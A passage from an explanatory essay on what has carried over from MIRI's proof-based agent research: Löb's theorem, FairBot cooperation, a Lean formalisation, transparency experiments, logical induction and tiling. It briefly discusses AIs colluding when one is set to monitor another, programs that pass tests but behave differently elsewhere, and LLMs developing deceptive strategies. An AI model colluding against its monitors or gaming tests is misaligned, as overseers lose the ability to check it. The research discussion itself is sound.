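This isn't enough for knowledge. The problem is a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so the logic has proved D, and by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The argument, known as the paradox of the knower, uses truth and necessitation, which Ahrenbach keeps, and doesn't need positive introspection. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem does not follow in the repaired logics, but this doesn't show that they stay consistent once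 they contain self-referential sentences. The repair for belief looks more promising, because the same argument doesn't apply to beliefs that may be false.

### Trained neural networks

A trained neural network has no list of axioms and no built-in symbol for "I can prove this". It also fails to meet the conditions of Löb's theorem, since it may accept both A and "if A, then B" but still reject B, and it may know something without recognising that it does. Löb's theorem therefore does not apply to the network directly. Neither do Ahrenbach's contradictions, because his agents know every consequence of what they know.

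The contrary-program argument does apply to neural networks, since they are computable predictors. Anyone can write a script that queries a network about whether the script will print 1, then does the opposite. But this only makes the network wrong about a script written to defeat it. If the network's answers are random, it may even answer "yes" half the time, as a reflective oracle does. The failure would matter more in a contest between two networks of similar ability, each predicting the other.

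A network's trust in its own later conclusions comes from training rather than from a theory, and it can be too strong or too weak. Developers can measure how often the network is right when it claims to be 90% sure, which is how Open Philanthropy's adviser expected a probabilistic reasoner to judge itself. The theorems don't rule out a good record on this test, but they don't guarantee that it will continue after the network helps build a more capable successor.

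Logical induction has not been shown to describe what training does, although in both cases a predictor improves by correcting errors that something else can detect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results for reasoners that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Nobody has shown that training on a finite set of examples produces such a reasoner, or one close enough for the self-trust theorem to hold approximately, so Soares's argument about approximations may not apply.

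The original obstacle can still arise when developers put a network inside a system that uses proofs, such as Amin's. The language model in that system has no explicit notion of provability, but the gate that checks its proposals does. Löb's theorem would therefore apply if the system had to approve, on general grounds, a new gate that used the same proof rules.

### A claimed barrier to verifiably safe AGI

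Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much broader claim in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm can both certify a truly general, self-modifying AI as safe and ensure that the certificate stays valid as the AI changes. He says this follows from the same laws that make the halting problem undecidable.

For an AI that doesn't change, he relies on Rice's theorem, which Steinhardt had discussed in 2013. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. This result applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status" instead of "is safe". He adds that a supervising AI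 would not help, because one strong enough to check a general AI would itself need to be checked.

These theorems concern *all* programs, but a designer needs to verify only one and can choose one that is easy to verify, such as the dam controller that can only ever open one gate by a hand's width. Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. He writes that an AI restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can fall outside his theorem, though the restriction somewhat limits its ability to improve, and that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question. He also accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite machine, although the check may take impossibly long.

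One of his main conclusions doesn't follow from the theorem. He claims that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is, but his own example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the rule for self-modification makes the next version run forever on every input except 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is right whenever the current version is safe. No algorithm can decide, in this example, whether the *current* program is safe. His claim is true for some other rules, which supports the weaker conclusion that no single method can predict the effect of every rule.

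His argument about practical testing has a similar gap. For any checker that looks at a program's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, he constructs a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. He is right about such checkers, which supports Fallenstein's distrust of experiments, but he is wrong to claim that every checker that finishes must work this way. A checker can also read the code. If no instruction in the dam controller can open a gate further than a hand's width, a short proof covers every possible sensor reading without testing any.

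Designers have less of this freedom when they train a neural network, because they choose the training process but not the resulting program. They can't simply pick a program that is easy to prove safe. Verifying the network may well be impractical because of its size and because nobody can yet state exactly what "safe" should mean for it, but neither problem comes from a diagonal argument.

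## What has carried over from the proof-based models

MIRI's researchers studied proof-based agents as toy models and never planned to run them. In her 2013 interview, Fallenstein hoped the work would produce "insights that lead to insights", which would help with the next, more realistic problem. Thirteen years later, enough work has been published to check how far this has happened.

Four kinds of thing could have carried over:

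- *A theorem* carries over if it is also true of the new agents.
- *A proof technique* carries over if researchers reuse the steps of an old argument to prove something new.
- *A concept* carries over if later work depends on a notion or question that the proof-based models made precise.
- *A diagnosis* carries over if a new design fails for a reason that the models identified, or if its designers avoid the failure because they knew the reason.

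It also matters what kind of system a result carries over to, because it can pass from one toy model to another for years without reaching an AI system that anyone uses.

### Löb's theorem as an aid to cooperation

The clearest case comes from game theory, where Löb's theorem helps the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently will both defect.

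In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 points and neither would do better by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this cooperation is very fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

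Critch's own example, FairBot, can cooperate with opponents that aren't identical to it. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither seems able to go first. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints. All of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate. Leaving aside the limit on proof length, the argument is short:

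1. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy".
2. FairBot's code shows that if a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate. So T proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
4. FairBot therefore finds a proof of P, and both copies cooperate.

In the dam example, if T had proved "if it is provable that surge leads to G, then surge leads to G", it would have allowed a flood, because a proof about the river doesn't affect the river. By contrast, a proof about FairBot affects its behavior, because its code makes it cooperate when it finds one.

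The programs don't have to be copies, or even be written in the same programming language. Suppose A cooperates if T proves that B will, and B cooperates if T proves that A will. Let P now be "both cooperate". Any proof of P yields a proof that each program cooperates, so T again proves □P → P, and both cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs for ever, though. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues described this kind of cooperation only for idealised agents that no computer could run. Critch had to show that Löb's theorem still works when proofs have a maximum length, even though each step of its proof uses up some of that length. For example, if T proves "if A, then B" in *a* symbols and A in *b* symbols, its proof of B takes about *a* + *b* symbols.

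Critch kept track of these costs and proved a bounded version of the theorem. In simplified form, let p(k) be a statement about programs with a limit of k symbols, and suppose T proves that, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k).

Then, for every k above some threshold, p(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols.

T can prove the claim once for all large k, so the proof doesn't need an endless regress in which FairBot proves that FairBot proves that FairBot cooperates, and so on. That single proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so it fits within a large enough limit. Critch used the theorem to show that, given high enough limits, any two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that the other does.

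A bounded form of Löb's theorem has carried over to game theory, along with the technique of deriving □P → P from a program's code, but neither helps an agent approve its successor.

### The theory in a proof checker

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds this theory in the proof checker Lean. Critch's version of Löb's theorem rested on several assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can reason about its own proofs. The paper chooses one system, Peano Arithmetic with symbols for the two moves, and proves the properties it needs. A bounded version of inner checking, the fact that T proves □A → □□A, took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checked every proof, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning.

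Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about a FairBot that plays against CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Both programs have the same limit on proof length. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem:

1. If someone swaps "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, the result is another proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two symbols alike.
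2. The same swap turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot. So when they play each other, they must make opposite moves.
3. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

In another case, Löb's theorem prevents a program from working as intended. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But the sentence it tries to prove is automatically true if the program itself defects, so a proof that it will defect also proves that sentence and makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it then defects against everyone, provided its proof-search limit is high enough. This diagnosis carried over from provability logic to the design of a toy program. The mistake also suggests that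 intuition about such programs is unreliable even among people who know the theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues could not settle every pairing. Suppose a program searches, within a set limit, for a proof that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the program cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program defects, and "This program defects" is true but has no proof within that limit. In general, proving that a search has failed may take more symbols than the search was allowed.

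This matters when one program's move depends on another's failure to find a proof. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, the outcomes of 9 depend on the open question of roughly how many symbols a proof system needs to prove that it has no *short* proof of a contradiction. So when proofs have a maximum length, a difficulty related to Gödel's second theorem returns as a question about proof length.

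Inner checking, which took so many lines of Lean, may be avoidable. Payor has found ways for proof-based agents to cooperate without Löb's theorem, at least when proofs have no maximum length. He starts from the idea that an agent should cooperate when it can prove that its opponents would cooperate if it did. The result now called Payor's lemma is:

If T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P.

Its proof needs only checking and chaining:

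1. T proves P → (□P → P) by ordinary logic. By checking and chaining, T proves □P → □(□P → P).
2. Joined to the assumption, this gives □P → P.
3. By checking, T proves □(□P → P).
4. By the assumption again, T proves P.

Suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □P → P, where P is "both agents cooperate". The lemma's assumption then follows from their code, so both cooperate. The argument needs no self-referential sentence, so it is more likely than Löb's theorem to carry over to agents that don't reason by proof.

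### How much programs must know about each other

An AI system will rarely have another system's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore tested programs that are given only a probability for each program the opponent might be. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes the program more cautious.

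The experiment used eight programs and varied α and the level of transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At each setting, Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs became more common when they scored above average.

With full transparency, every simulated population settled on complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With partial transparency, there was a sharp threshold for cooperation. When the information concerned how programs behave and α was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 consisted of mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about similarity of code. When programs required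 certainty, cooperation needed full transparency. These figures all assume that unsettled searches fail. If they succeed instead, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

People sometimes don't want AIs to cooperate. If developers use one AI to report on another, and both AIs would do better if neither reported, cooperation between them is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of such arrangements should control what the AIs can learn about each other.

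They also prove that partial information makes no difference to the possible outcomes if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. Then, if players don't choose at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. Testing programs on sample inputs still allows such hidden changes, because a program can behave well on every test and differently on other inputs. Trained neural networks seem close to this case, since testing them is much easier than working out from their weights what they will do.

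No language model played in these experiments. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to behave similarly, but admit a large gap between such models and their toy programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations, and found that cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising strategies emerged. This is the closest this line of research has come to current AI, but the concept they tested is Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, which is older than MIRI's proof-based agents and doesn't require Löb's theorem.

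### Where logical induction came from

Logical induction gave an agent a form of self-trust that the proof-based agents lacked. In 2016, Soares traced logical induction to two papers that MIRI had published that year, rather than to work on proof-based agents.

The first, *Inductive Coherence*, offered a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them. If two claims can't both be true, for instance, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false. The other, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, gave an algorithm that learns from patterns in a long series of reports, such as "program 37 has just stopped with output 1", to predict later ones. Soares agreed with a reviewer that neither result was very impressive alone, but he was surprised that the simple methods for the two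 tasks were incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

This work started from Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to weigh possible programs as hypotheses. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property it can express. The obvious way to apply Solomonoff induction to arithmetic fails because it treats these axioms as independent guesses, and so gives zero probability to all of them being true together. This problem is about probability and would have arisen even if nobody had noticed the Löbian obstacle.

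Soares credits no theorem or proof technique from the tiling work. He had every reason to advertise the older research to a possible funder, so the omission is fairly good evidence that it contributed neither. The tiling work did contribute the idea that a theory of reasoning should provide self-trust. Soares wrote that one of MIRI's goals was to turn intuitions such as people's trust in themselves into mathematics, and Garrabrant and colleagues then proved a theorem about self-trust.

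The idea of requiring slight imprecision may have carried over too. The imprecision that logical induction requires of its traders resembles that in the 2013 work on probabilistic reflection, which was a response to the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein, Demski and Soares wrote *Inductive Coherence* with Garrabrant, so the group knew the earlier result. But Soares doesn't mention this influence, and the requirement could have come from the mathematics of markets.

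### Tiling without proof

In *Seeking Collaborators* (November 2024), Demski invited others to help him prove new tiling theorems. He explained that researchers had started with logic because it had good tools for self-reference, while probability theory had none. Reflective oracles later gave probability theory such tools, but they made trust too easy. An agent with a reflective oracle can predict the output of any computation, including its successor's, so it never has to trust a successor that it can't predict.

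Logical induction avoids this, and Demski mentions one limited tiling result for agents based on it. In that result, an agent comes to trust its own later actions over any other series of actions that an efficient program could list. Nobody has yet extended the result to tiling in general. A LessWrong post from June 2018 about tiling with logical inductors has "Why it's Hard" in its title.

When a commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was, Demski answered that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought that results about probabilities could be strong enough, and that their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought an agent that maximises expected value was a better model than one that tries to prove every action safe. He still wants proofs, but from researchers rather than the agent, and about the system as a whole. The researchers would prove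 that its safety properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens if those assumptions are only roughly true. At the dam, the agent would estimate the risk of a flood, and its designers would prove theorems about how it judges successors.

The results now depend on what the designers assume about the agent, and one of those assumptions has changed (Demski, 2026, *Understanding Trust Project Update*). *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Hsia and Rapoport, treated self-modification as a separate class of actions that have known effects and always work. His next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), dropped this distinction and assumes that the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. For example, opening a gate at the dam might splash water on the control computer. Demski calls the change an incremental improvement, and it is a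 sensible one because an agent in the real world can damage its reasoning without meaning to rewrite itself.

Another assumption is that logical inductors are a good model of limited reasoners. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a programme that matches new safety researchers with mentors, describes a project with two inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other. In another description for MATS, Demski says that absolute safety cannot be proved without any assumptions. He wants researchers to keep track of the assumptions they need and connect them rigorously in a safety argument.

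The 2013 work therefore survives mainly as a concept, Vingean reflection, which is the problem of trusting an agent that one can't predict in detail. In the discussion under Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), a participant suggested that tiling was about high-fidelity copying. The reply was that the hard part is trusting such an agent, not copying.

Very few people work on tiling. In 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and still did. He took on four mentees in 2025. He thought tiling theorems had a long way to go before they could lead to concrete advice that wasn't obvious. By January 2026, his hopes for describing agency and alignment precisely rested mostly on Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts.

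Some work on proof-based tiling also continues. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has an agent prove that there *will be* a proof of safety, instead of proving safety directly. This suits the dam agent, which can already show that its successor will act only on a proof. Payor notes that the idea is more than a decade old and expects his version to be brittle.

### Keeping one level fixed

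The commenter who asked Demski about the Löbian obstacle preferred to avoid full self-modification. Under this proposal, an AI could learn and become very powerful, but some human-written level of its learning algorithm would stay fixed. This might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with desirable properties. The commenter thought current deep learning already works this way, since training changes a network's weights but not the procedure that adjusts them.

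Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system leaves its own improvement alone. If people don't understand the algorithm that training produced, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Proving what the system converges to wouldn't be enough either, because an interesting system would take too long to converge. The commenter replied that good enough guarantees about the whole system would also cover any agents inside it, but doubted that people could develop such guarantees within two decades.

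The proposal resembles the protected layer in Wu and colleagues' statistical gate, with the important difference that Wu and colleagues know exactly what their layer contains. Under the proposal, an AI would not need to approve a replacement for its own learning algorithm, which would remove most of the Löbian obstacle. But developers already use AI to help design its successors' training. A training procedure that stays fixed during one run can change before the next, so people would have to keep the AI from influencing the change or check its proposals themselves.

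### Which results would have come anyway

Löbian cooperation is a fact about proof-based agents, so it would not exist without them. Researchers had already discovered that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, and others now study programs that simulate their opponents without using logic. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem probably did depend on the proof-based models, because few logicians had a reason to want it. Soares counted it among the benefits of "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

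Logical induction could probably have been developed without the proof-based models, since they play little part in Soares's account. It is less clear that the self-trust theorem would have been found without them. A logical inductor would have had the property anyway, but someone had to think to look for it.

Even without the proof-based work on tiling, people would surely have worried about whether an AI keeps its goals as it changes, because this concern follows from the idea of an intelligence explosion. But they might not have asked for an agent that trusts an equal without predicting its actions. The Löbian obstacle made that requirement precise by showing that an apparently sensible agent fails to meet it.

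Fallenstein's insights led to others, though seldom about the problem she had in mind. The longest chain runs from Löb's theorem through FairBot and Critch's bounded version to the experiments on transparency. It ends in practical advice about preventing collusion between AIs, which nobody has yet tested beyond toy programs. This work doesn't address whether an AI's goals will survive a rewrite.
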